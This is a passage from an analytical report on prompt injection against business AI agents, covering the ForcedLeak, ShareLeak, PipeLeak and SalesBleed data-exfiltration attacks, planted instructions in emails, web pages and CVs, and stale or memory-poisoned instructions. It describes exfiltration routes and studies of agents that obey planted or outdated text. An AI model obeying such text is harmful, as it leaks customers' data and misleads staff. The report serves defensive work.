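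The dates and patch records also suggest that ShareLeak got past a safety check that was already in place, and Claw Times appears to have misread the story. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, and the patch followed on 15 January 2026. Capsule's launch announcement describes the flaw as "patched". Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, links to a patch advisory, and the copy of Microsoft's ratings in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists an official fix and no known exploitation. None of these accounts describes a test of the patched system, so they don't show how well the patch would hold against a differently worded comment.

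Microsoft made the change on its own service, so customers didn't have to install anything. VentureBeat still advises companies with agents that run on SharePoint forms to check their logs for 24 November to 15 January. A company whose form was already public in October should probably start earlier, because the flaw existed before Capsule found it.

### PipeLeak and Salesforce's reply

Capsule's other attack, PipeLeak, again targets Agentforce through its public lead forms. An outsider submits a lead containing an instruction, and an employee later asks the agent to review the lead. The agent then retrieves CRM records and emails them to the attacker. The employee sees no sign that data has left the company.

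Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses, its main defence after ForcedLeak, did not stop PipeLeak, because the list controls web links and PipeLeak used the agent's authorised email tool. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his team never reached a limit on how much the agent would send. CSO Online confirms that Capsule demonstrated the theft of many records at once. That doesn't mean anyone extracted a complete customer database, and Zenity's test of the McKinsey replica had shown that one email can hold only a limited amount of data.

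CSO Online reports that Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data left "configuration-specific", meaning that customers could already make the agent ask a person before sending an email. Capsule replied that an agent that needs approval for everything isn't much of an agent, and that the real problem was an insecure default.

Salesforce is right that a customer who had turned on approval would have had a chance to stop the email. But that is a weak answer to a complaint about defaults, because the customers most at risk are those who never changed the settings. Capsule's reply goes too far, since a firm could require approval only for emails to unfamiliar addresses.

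Salesforce may since have accepted the point about defaults. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, quotes the company as saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned on human confirmation by default for emails that agents send. Claw Times made a mistake about ShareLeak, so it would be unwise to rely on its report alone. When VentureBeat's article first appeared, Salesforce had not published an advisory about PipeLeak or entered it in the public catalogue.

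The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that both companies issued patches. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Both attacks were researchers' demonstrations, though the title could lead readers to think that criminals had stolen data.

| | ForcedLeak | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Field** | Description box on a Salesforce web form | Comment box on a SharePoint form | Entry on a public Salesforce lead form |
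| **Trigger** | An employee asks the agent to process the lead | Someone submits the form | An employee asks the agent to review the lead |
| **Data within reach** | Leads in the CRM, including email addresses | Customer names, addresses and phone numbers in SharePoint lists | Leads in the CRM, in bulk |
| **Way out** | Image request to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Email through Outlook | Email through the agent's own tool |
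| **Fix** | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses (September 2025) | Microsoft patched its own service (January 2026) | Salesforce reportedly fixed the demonstrated case and made human confirmation the default for email (April 2026) |

### Which faults belonged to the model?

All three attacks depended on a model following instructions in text from an anonymous visitor. Each also depended on decisions that have little to do with AI.

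The expired domain is the clearest example. Companies forget to renew domains, and a reviewer who had never heard of prompt injection could have found this one by checking Salesforce's list against the public register of domain names. The repair is also complete for that domain, because once Salesforce owned it again, no wording in a Description field could send data to a stranger there.

The ordinary software fault in ShareLeak was that the system pasted outside text into its system instructions. Microsoft classifies the flaw as "command injection", a category for software that fails to neutralise special characters in outside text. That label is only half right, because a comment can still influence the model when it arrives by a safer route. Microsoft can and should still keep comments out of the system instructions.

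The ordinary security fault in PipeLeak was excessive permission. An employee who wants a summary of one lead doesn't need an agent that can read every lead and email the results to any address. Security engineers were recommending the remedy, called least privilege, long before language models existed. It means giving a program only the access its current task requires.

The difference matters because the two kinds of fault behave differently after a repair. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead forms are an example. The company closed the image route in September 2025, and by April 2026 Capsule had found the email route. On 24 September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, which started from the same forms.

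Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that SalesBleed got around the trusted-address control itself by sending data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names. The demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but Zenity notes that the agent could have fetched anything its query tool could reach. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

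Within about a year, researchers put text into the same kind of form and got data out of Agentforce by three different routes. Each of Salesforce's repairs made theft harder, but none addressed the problem that the agent would follow instructions written in a lead. A firm that judges its safety by the number of patches could easily overestimate it.

### What the design of a form can change

After ForcedLeak, the standard advice was to validate and sanitise what people type. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, recommends strict input validation and injection detection for every field that outsiders control. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) advises companies to treat form entries as untrusted data. This is good advice, but a form's designer still has to work out what it means for each field.

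The letting firm's easiest change would be to cap its message box at 500 characters, which is enough to ask about parking and pets. A cap leaves an attacker less room for multi-step directions or a long imitation of a system message, and makes odd entries easier for staff to spot. But it can't stop a short instruction. The sentence that Jason Gibson hid in his exam question would have fitted, and so would one asking an agent to mark an applicant as approved. An attacker can also submit the form more than once, and an agent that summarises the week's enquiries will read all the entries together.

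The server has to enforce any limit on form entries. If only the web page enforces it, an attacker can bypass it by sending entries straight to the server.

Limiting a field to fixed choices, dates or numbers is the only measure available to a form designer that keeps planted instructions out without anyone having to recognise them. If the visitor picks a property from a list of 20, and the server rejects any other value, then the firm has written every value the field can hold. The visitor can choose a misleading one but can't add a sentence. Nor can they add one to a move-in date that the server stores as a date, or to a number of tenants that it stores as a number.

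Limiting a form to fixed choices has a drawback, because people contact businesses about things that no list anticipates, and many forms end with a free-text box marked "Other". One compromise is to keep that box but show its contents only to staff, while the agent sorts enquiries by the fixed fields. The agent will sometimes sort an enquiry badly because the important detail was in text it couldn't see. That seems acceptable for a letting firm, but a firm that bought the agent to read long explanations from customers would lose most of the benefit.

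Names and addresses fall between structured data and free text. Labelling a box "Surname" doesn't restrict what anyone types in it, though a designer may overlook this because the field looks structured. Real names contain spaces, hyphens, apostrophes and letters from many alphabets, and some are very long. Any rule loose enough to admit them all will also admit a short English sentence, and a stricter rule will turn away real customers.

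Addresses are harder still because genuine ones can include instructions. Someone might enter "Flat 3, use the side door, leave parcels with number 16", so a filter that rejected every entry containing instructions would also reject real addresses. The firm can have most visitors choose their address from an official list, but new buildings and foreign addresses will still need a free-text box. Even an email address can contain words, since the part before the @ can be up to 64 characters long. A phone number is easier, because the server can discard everything except digits and a plus sign.

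## What do planted instructions ask for, and how common are they?

Nearly all the attacks in the last two sections tried to get confidential data out of a company. One reason is that they were carried out by researchers, who need to show that a flaw is serious and can do that well with leaked customer records. Someone with a stake in a particular business may want something else, such as a payment, a job interview or a phishing email that nobody questions.

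### Five aims

The aim of a planted instruction determines how much access the agent needs and who is likely to notice.

| Aim | What the agent needs | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Take data out | Confidential data and a way to send it outside | Often nobody at the time, though the agent's logs may show the message or web request |
| Change a payment or record | Permission to make the change, or a colleague who acts on what the agent writes | The real supplier or customer, perhaps weeks later |
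| Tilt a judgement (a score, summary or approval) | Only the outside text and somebody who relies on the result | Probably nobody, unless a person compares the result with the original |
| Hide a warning | The job of summarising or filtering messages | An employee who opens the original message |
| Pass the text on | A tool that sends mail, or saves files where other agents will read them | The recipients, if a person reads what arrives |

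An attacker may be able to redirect a payment even when the agent has no access to the accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reports an example from Barracuda, an email security company, in which an invoice email contained hidden text instructing an AI summariser to add a fake priority task to its summary: changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary would make the change and send the money to the attacker. The letting firm could lose a payment this way even if it removed the accounting tool from its agent.

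Planted instructions can do more harm when an agent has more access. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes Ben Gibney as calling a summariser with permission to send emails or approve requests "a much higher-severity target". But a summariser without those permissions can still be used to hide information. In a demonstration that ReversingLabs describes, an email contained hidden instructions to ignore the visible message and summarise the hidden text instead, so an employee who read only the summary would not learn what the visible message said.

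Planted instructions can also ask an AI to show a false warning. In July 2025, a researcher showed that hidden text in an email could make Google's Gemini add a fake security alert to its summary, with a phone number for bogus technical support, according to IT Brew's *In summary* (2025). Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive found that the attack still worked five days after the findings were published, though Gemini began by mentioning that the email's signature contained a hidden warning.

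People may fall for phishing more easily when it comes through their AI assistant than when it comes in an ordinary email. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports on tests in which Permiso Security used emails containing planted instructions to steer Microsoft Copilot's answers, and in one case got it to search internal information. Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instructions. The article says security training teaches employees to distrust emails, but they tend to trust what their assistant tells them.

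Planted text can spread itself only through a chain of agents that read and send messages with no person in between. Greshake and colleagues described this possibility in 2023, but none of the real-traffic studies below reports a case.

### Crude commands and ordinary requests

A crude planted instruction orders the model to drop its current task and do something else. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes one that Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found at the bottom of an engineer's CV. The instruction, written in white text and addressed to ChatGPT, was to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. Taylor saw it only because he had turned all the text black. Once visible, such a line is obviously out of place, and software can search for the usual phrases.

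Other planted text reads like something the sender might normally write. An email in a supplier's name might say that the supplier's bank details have changed and ask the reader to use the new ones. Real suppliers send such emails too, and a fraudulent one can match an honest one word for word, differing only in who sent it and who owns the account.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that general-purpose detectors can do badly when the wording is ordinary. Of the 10,000 real CVs they assembled, 100 contained hidden text that they had confirmed by hand. One published detector found seven of the 100, and another found five. A third found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 clean CVs, so it is useless in practice.

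The two detectors that missed nearly everything look for explicit commands, but most of the hidden text was just more CV content, such as a list of programming languages, which reads the same whether it is hidden or visible. Zhang and colleagues did better with two detectors of their own, which look for text that the software can read but a person can't see. These work only if the sender has hidden something, so they would miss a false request to change bank details written in plain sight.

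### Attempts in real email

Reports about planted instructions often mix up researchers' demonstrations, attempts against real targets, and confirmed losses. According to IDM's *Threat Spotlight*, Barracuda said in July 2025 that its analysts had "found attacks" in which harmless-looking emails contained hidden prompts. But Barracuda's main example was a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and the steps closely resemble those of EchoLeak, which only researchers are known to have used. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a public challenge in which participants wrote emails to make an AI assistant use its tools without permission. Those emails were hostile, but they also count as demonstrations because the target was simulated.

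Barracuda offered better evidence on 7 October 2026, when it described a phishing campaign aimed at both readers and their AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen logins or malware. The email also contained hidden text meant for the assistant. If the reader overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent and prompt them to return to it.

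These were real attempts, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The magazine's account describes what the hidden text could do but doesn't report that any assistant obeyed it. It also calls two other cases real-world examples, the invoice email and a CV with an instruction for a screening tool to give the candidate 10 out of 10. It provides no count or victim for either.

The campaign suggests a change since July 2025, when a Google spokesperson and an analyst at the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that they had not yet seen active attacks like the Gemini demonstration.

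Harmless padding seems to be a more common kind of hidden text. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, researchers at the email security company Sublime Security, described phishing emails that contained it. One was a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that included the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. Another was a fake health insurance announcement that included a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

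The sender hopes that this much ordinary text will lead an AI mail filter to classify the whole message as harmless. The padding contains no request, but its aim is to hide a warning, one of the five aims. Sublime's software caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week, and said of the tactic, "We did not see it work".

That last remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a filter company mostly learns about the attacks its filter catches. Wescott might never have learned of an email that fooled Sublime's software. By contrast, Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda had identified more than 1 million phishing attacks with hidden padding, and that the technique was proving effective against both older filters and AI-based ones. Spammers were padding emails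 long before language models existed, so this figure can't show how many senders were targeting AI.

Bertiger and Wescott also write that they seldom see the crude commands that make headlines, and put them at "less than 1%". They don't say whether that means 1% of the prompt injections they see, 1% of all malicious email, or 1% of something else. They describe attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proof of concept, and expect few real ones until such agents are common.

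*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reported that padding still made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. It also described one campaign to steal passwords whose hidden text was much closer to researchers' demonstrations, though that text, like the padding, was aimed at security software.

Sublime Security's sales page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, uses "direct" for emails meant to make an agent act and "indirect" for hidden text meant to fool a filter. Under the more usual definition, both are indirect, so Sublime's terms can confuse anyone comparing these reports.

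None of these figures gives the rate of planted instructions. Sublime sees only its own customers' mail, and one "unique case" may represent thousands of copies, so its few dozen cases a week can't be compared directly with the 8.3 billion phishing emails that Microsoft detected in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paubox.

Mailboxes are private, so most of the evidence comes from mail providers and companies that sell protection. Barracuda launched a new AI-based email product in June 2026, as Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) reports, and benefits if customers think their assistants are under attack. That interest is no reason to think Barracuda invented the October campaign, but it does make it notable that the company gave no figure for the campaign when it was able to count a million padded emails.

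Sublime has a similar interest, but Bertiger and Wescott played down the most alarming version of the threat, which makes them more believable on that point. They have more to gain from claiming that padding is the real problem, since their product catches it.

### What people plant on web pages

Outsiders can search public web pages for planted instructions, but not the world's mailboxes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) is a large study of public web pages. Its main source was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

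The researchers searched every page for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. Many matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so they reviewed the matches in groups and then checked the unclear ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages came from only 285 hosts.

Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for computers connected to the internet, found more planted instructions, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages. Because these searches were targeted, they can't show how common planted instructions are.

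More than half of these instructions were meant to make an AI system produce junk, such as random numbers or endless repetition. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Some had more than one purpose. In the Common Crawl sample, four out of five instructions came from the site's own operator, often as a defence against companies that collect web pages in bulk.

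Planted instructions that would worry a business were less common. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Another 157 contained commands, for example to delete a database table. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those asked only for the AI system's own instructions.

These figures describe web pages, and the mix of aims in email is probably different. A website's owner writes for any crawler that visits, while someone who emails the letting firm has chosen a target and may know what its agent can do. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login.

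The search method affects the results too. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the planted instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, and they advise defenders to look for that pattern first. But many of the phrases they searched for were commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they were bound to find many of these. Text that reads like an ordinary business request would rarely have matched. They acknowledge that their count is a lower bound that misses disguised wording and other languages.

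They also cite a Google report of a 32% increase in malicious instructions on web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. They note that the report doesn't estimate how common such instructions are, so readers can't tell how large the increase was in absolute terms.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applications provide the best measurements so far of outsiders trying to influence a judgement. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs from 2019 to 2025, taken from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Ordinary software first picked out text that was too small or faint for a person to see. A language model then judged whether each piece was an attempt to manipulate a screening system or a formatting accident. This process flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

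The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. Their own checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, caused by things like decorative text and watermark fragments. The detectors may also have missed many CVs. The researchers checked 100 that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but that result is still compatible with up to about 3% of all passed CVs containing something hidden. At that rate, the detectors would have missed more CVs than they flagged.

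Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction. Most contained hidden skills, and others contained made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The study's percentages imply that roughly 140 CVs contained a command, or about one in 1,400. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, where some of the researchers work, reports that at least 1% of CVs contained hidden instructions. That overstates the number of CVs with commands more than tenfold.

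Hidden skills are a borderline case because the applicant wants the software to do something its operator didn't ask for, but the trick also works on a simple program that counts keywords. In one of the study's two datasets, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, before many employers used language models for screening. Much of what the study measured is therefore a practice that predates AI screening.

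The rate in that dataset rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, which begins in July 2024, the rate fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. These declines are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, repeats that claim. The estimated number of such CVs kept growing in the second dataset, but only because applications grew faster than the rate fell.

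Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles 300 million CVs a year, found white text in 1% of those it processed over six months, according to Entrepreneur. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, finds hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, but its head of data science told The Independent that the share of all CVs was probably a "single digit percentage". The 10% figure may be higher because the AI system scans an unusual selection of CVs or counts more things as hidden text.

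Fortune (2025) reports a much higher figure from a Greenhouse survey, in which 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections to get past AI filters. This doesn't strictly contradict Greenhouse's own figure of 1%, because the survey would count a person who tried it once in a hundred applications. Many respondents also probably understood the question loosely. The 1% is the better figure for an employer estimating how many CVs to check.

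Nobody has shown how often hidden text gets an applicant an interview. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions and chose not to test the attacks on working systems. *ResumeShield* cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-praise reliably raised an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage presumably shrinks as more applicants do the same.

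People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes an applicant for a legal and compliance job whose CV contained about 1,500 characters of white text telling AI systems to rate them highly. The company's chief executive found the text. A human resources director quoted in the article says recruiters often read applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates, so a hidden prompt may not help the applicant much.

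### Confirmed losses

There is much less evidence of harm than of attempts. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) states that prompt injection has only a handful of confirmed victims so far. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no commercial reason to understate the number.

Some victims may not realise that a planted instruction was involved. If the letting firm pays a fraudster because its agent's summary included a false task, the bookkeeper will probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, and nobody may think to search the original email for hidden text. An employer who interviews the wrong candidate has even less reason to look.

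## What goes wrong when old text stays in the file or in the agent's memory?

An agent can pay the wrong account because of an email that was honest and correct when its author sent it. A stale instruction is an instruction or fact that was valid at the time of writing but has since expired or given way to a newer one. Business files are full of them, because people send the new version and rarely go back to delete the old one. The letting firm could easily have these four:

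- The plumber gave his bank details in March and changed banks in May. His latest email is a short reply about a tap, and the thread quoted below it still contains the March details.
- A tenant signed a letter that let her brother deal with the firm on her behalf until 30 April. In June he asks for her rent statement, and the agent finds the letter in her file.
- Last year's guideline let staff approve repairs of up to £400 themselves. This year's lowers the limit to £250, and the shared drive has both.
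- The plumber sent an invoice for £180, then a corrected one for £150. A colleague later forwarded the first email again, so the folder now has two copies of the wrong invoice and one of the right one.

A bookkeeper could make any of these mistakes too, but she might remember that the plumber changed banks, whereas the agent has only what the software puts in its context.

### Why models don't know which version is in force

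*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test built on 644 official customs documents, uses the term "version resolution" for identifying which version governs the date in question. The older version stays correct for its own period. If a landlord disputes a repair from last November, the £400 guideline is the right one to check, so the firm can't solve the problem by deleting everything old.

Retrieval causes part of the trouble because an embedding search ranks documents by subject, and two versions of a document have the same subject. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", whose old and new versions both match a question about it almost equally well. The paper also cites results in which *VersionRAG* (2025), a retrieval system that tracks document versions, correctly answered 90% of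 questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

When both the old and new versions reach the agent's context, the number of copies and their order can influence the answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one, so duplicate attachments are a concern. The effect may be modest, since *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition mattered less when the context already contained documents on both sides. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that models often detect a conflict internally but still give too much weight to whichever evidence comes first, which would be the oldest text in a customer file sorted by date.

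Putting a date on each document helps less than one might expect. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They first asked models each question with no document. When a model answered correctly, they asked it again with one outdated document in the context. Each document was based on a real official source.

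With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Business agents often have a similar instruction because firms want answers from their own files. Both models date from 2024, but in a separate stress test, the newer GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

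For 50 of the cases, the researchers then changed only the date of the question, so that the old guidance was in force on one date and obsolete on the other. The models' answers changed little. But when the text stated when the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

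So "valid until 30 April" is far more useful to a large model than "written on 3 March". The tenant's letter has an end date, but the plumber's email doesn't, because people don't usually give an expiry date with their bank details.

The models in this experiment could fall back on their training, but an agent can't do that for the plumber's bank account. *HoH* (2025), an earlier test, found that adding outdated passages to current ones substantially reduced accuracy, and that outdated passages alone did more harm than having no relevant passage.

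### Noticing the conflict, then ignoring it

Even a model that can identify outdated information may act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested. In cases like the Seattle one, it was right 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the request was worded as if the old fact were still true. When the change was indirect, such as a broken leg that stops someone cycling to work, the figures fell to 69% and 14%.

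Newer models may do better, but the gap matters because ordinary requests contain assumptions. An employee is more likely to write "her brother's authorised, so send him the statement" than to ask whether the brother's authority has expired.

Coding agents show a similar gap. They often work from an instruction file, which contains a project's standing rules. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on projects whose rules no longer matched the code. The agents followed the old rules in 649 of 720 choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but followed the file in 86.4% of its choices. The operator had left outdated rules in place, and an agent is supposed to follow its operator's written rules, so this isn't exactly a malfunction.

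*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) suggests that correcting an outdated instruction file stops agents from following the old text. Agents followed an outdated line in 78 of 80 runs in one case and 55 of 80 in another, but in no runs once the line was correct. In a third case, the outdated line did no harm in any of 84 runs because the agents quickly found the right file without it.

In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test in a simulated workplace, one agent had to update a project document and send it to a colleague. It found an old, closed email thread in which the employee had written that they had already sent the document, and took this as proof that the work was done. It never opened the notes it needed for the update. This is a single failed run, so we can't tell from it how often such mistakes happen.

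Text can also go stale while the agent is working. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent used the old figure, which was still in its context, and said the order didn't qualify.

### A payoff letter that is 14 days too old

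When someone in the US sells a mortgaged house, the company handling the sale has to pay off the loan. It asks the loan's servicer, which collects the payments, for a payoff letter. According to Nolo's *What happens if my mortgage servicer doesn't send me the payoff statement*, the letter gives the total owed with interest up to the planned payment date, the last day that total is valid, and instructions for sending the money. AmeriSave, a lender, warns that anyone who misses that last day may need a new letter, and CMG Home Loans (2025) advises customers to request one if the money is delayed.

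Suppose the seller owes $312,400 at 6.5% a year. Each day adds

$312,400 × 0.065 ÷ 365 ≈ $55.63

The sale is due on 2 June, and the letter is good through that day. Then the sale slips to 16 June. On 12 June, a colleague forwards the old thread to tell everyone the new date, with the letter still attached. The agent preparing the payment finds the letter and uses its total. The payment is short by

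14 × $55.63 ≈ $779

The letter is genuine and the account number is right, but the loan isn't fully paid, and interest continues to build up on what remains. Four dates were available to the agent's software:

| Date field | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the letter | 19 May | The letter is four weeks old, which may or may not matter |
| Good-through date | 2 June | The last day on which the total is enough |
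| Date the money will arrive | 16 June | The payment is 14 days too late for this letter |
| Date the software saved the file | 12 June | Nothing useful, and it makes the letter look new |

Software can use the second and third fields together to detect the mistake. Ordinary software can stop the payment whenever the arrival date is later than the good-through date, without a model interpreting the letter. It should compare the dates just before the money goes out, because a letter that was valid when the agent read it can expire before the payment arrives. A rule that chose the most recently saved file could have picked the old letter even if a new one had arrived on 11 June.

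The expiry check isn't enough on its own. The servicer might add a fee and issue a new letter before the first one expires, so the firm also needs a record of which letter replaced which. A forged letter can also have a valid date, and mortgage payments attract that kind of fraud.

### How a line outlives its message

Deleting the old email may not help, because the agent may already have copied a line from it into a summary, a customer record or its long-term memory. Long-term memory is a store of notes that the software keeps between jobs and searches when a new job begins.

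The copy often lacks the details someone would need to check it. If the plumber's March email becomes a note saying "plumber's account ends in 4471", the note leaves out the date and sender. The next summary may draw on that note, and an employee who later finds the number in the email, the note and the summary could reasonably take it as confirmed, even though the number came from a single email.

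Software that manages an agent's memory doesn't reliably update outdated entries. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in their test. When new information arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The old version then stayed in memory alongside the new one. Agents also sometimes fail to use the new version even when they retrieve it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the latest value was among the retrieved memories in 55 difficult test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

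Chao and colleagues got better results with a prototype that decides, as each new fact arrives, which older entries to keep, replace or retire. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. They designed both the test and the prototype, so it may do less well on other people's data. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar approach that keeps outdated memories as history but bars the agent from using them for current decisions. That would suit the repair guideline, which the firm may still need for last year's disputes.

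### Planted text in an agent's memory

Planted instructions can persist in the same way. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference might leak every later one too.

Their study is the most useful recent one on this because the attacker needs so little access. The attacker adds text once, to the result of a single tool call, such as an email or document the agent reads. They can't change the memory store, the system prompt, the user's requests or anything the agent reads later. Anybody who can email the letting firm has roughly that much access.

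The researchers built 155 sequences of ordinary tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Each task began with a fresh context, so the planted text could influence later tasks only through memory. The researchers tested five open-source memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6-Luna.

In the 93 sequences that involved only one kind of work, the agent obeyed the planted text immediately in 21% to 25% of runs, depending on the memory system. But four of the five systems stored some version of the text at least 97% of the time, and the fifth did so 61% of the time, so the text often entered memory even when the agent didn't immediately obey it.

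The agent then followed the instructions in the text in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and at least once in 15% to 46% of sequences. After an automated search improved the text's wording for each memory system, the share of later tasks in which it did so rose to between 9% and 46%.

The planted text also multiplied. When the agent acted on it, the software saved a record of that task, which created another entry with the same instruction. With the improved wording, these later copies were present in 37% to 63% of the cases where the agent retrieved planted text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like established practice. Deleting the first entry after an attack may therefore not be enough.

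A fuller memory weakened the attack. The researchers also ran longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work and started with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, which is probably closer to an agent in daily use. In these sequences, the improved text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one of the systems. But a low rate per task adds up over many tasks, and with another system the text still worked at least once in 45% of sequences.

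*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can only alter a document that the user shares with an assistant. In tests on six models, the whole attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time when the user later asked for something related to the false memory planted by the document. For unrelated requests, it never succeeded more than 5% of the time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often on agents that read and wrote memories more aggressively.

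### What version and expiry checks can catch

Neither the plumber's March email nor an attacker's planted instruction has current authority, though the plumber's email once did. A detector trained on malicious wording may catch the attacker's text, but the plumber's contains no such wording because it is an ordinary email from a real supplier. Looking for contradictory wording doesn't work well either. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a simple detector of that kind found only 18% of the sets of memories that conflicted.

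Version and expiry checks use dates and links between documents instead. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes contract software in which every version of a clause has a start date and all but the latest must have an end date. The software allows no gaps or overlaps between versions, so only one can be in force on any day. The letting firm could store its repair limit this way, so that the agent looks it up instead of searching a folder for guidelines.

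Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker measure. Ahmed and colleagues found that it reduced errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move the outdated document to the top.

Dividing the work between a model and a fixed rule can also help. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a model listed the candidate values and a separate step chose the current one. This raised accuracy on simple questions by an average of 10.8 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from splitting the task, since using a fixed rule instead of a model for the second step added only 2 points. A second test showed no benefit, so the method may help only when documents have explicit version information.

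A register of replacements is only as reliable as its entries, and an incomplete one can make a model less careful. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards, 48 in all, that had been replaced by newer ones. With a correct register, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup without AI would do the same.

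The researchers then removed half the replacements from the register, so it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the two documents alone, but caught one with the incomplete register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 from 13 to none.

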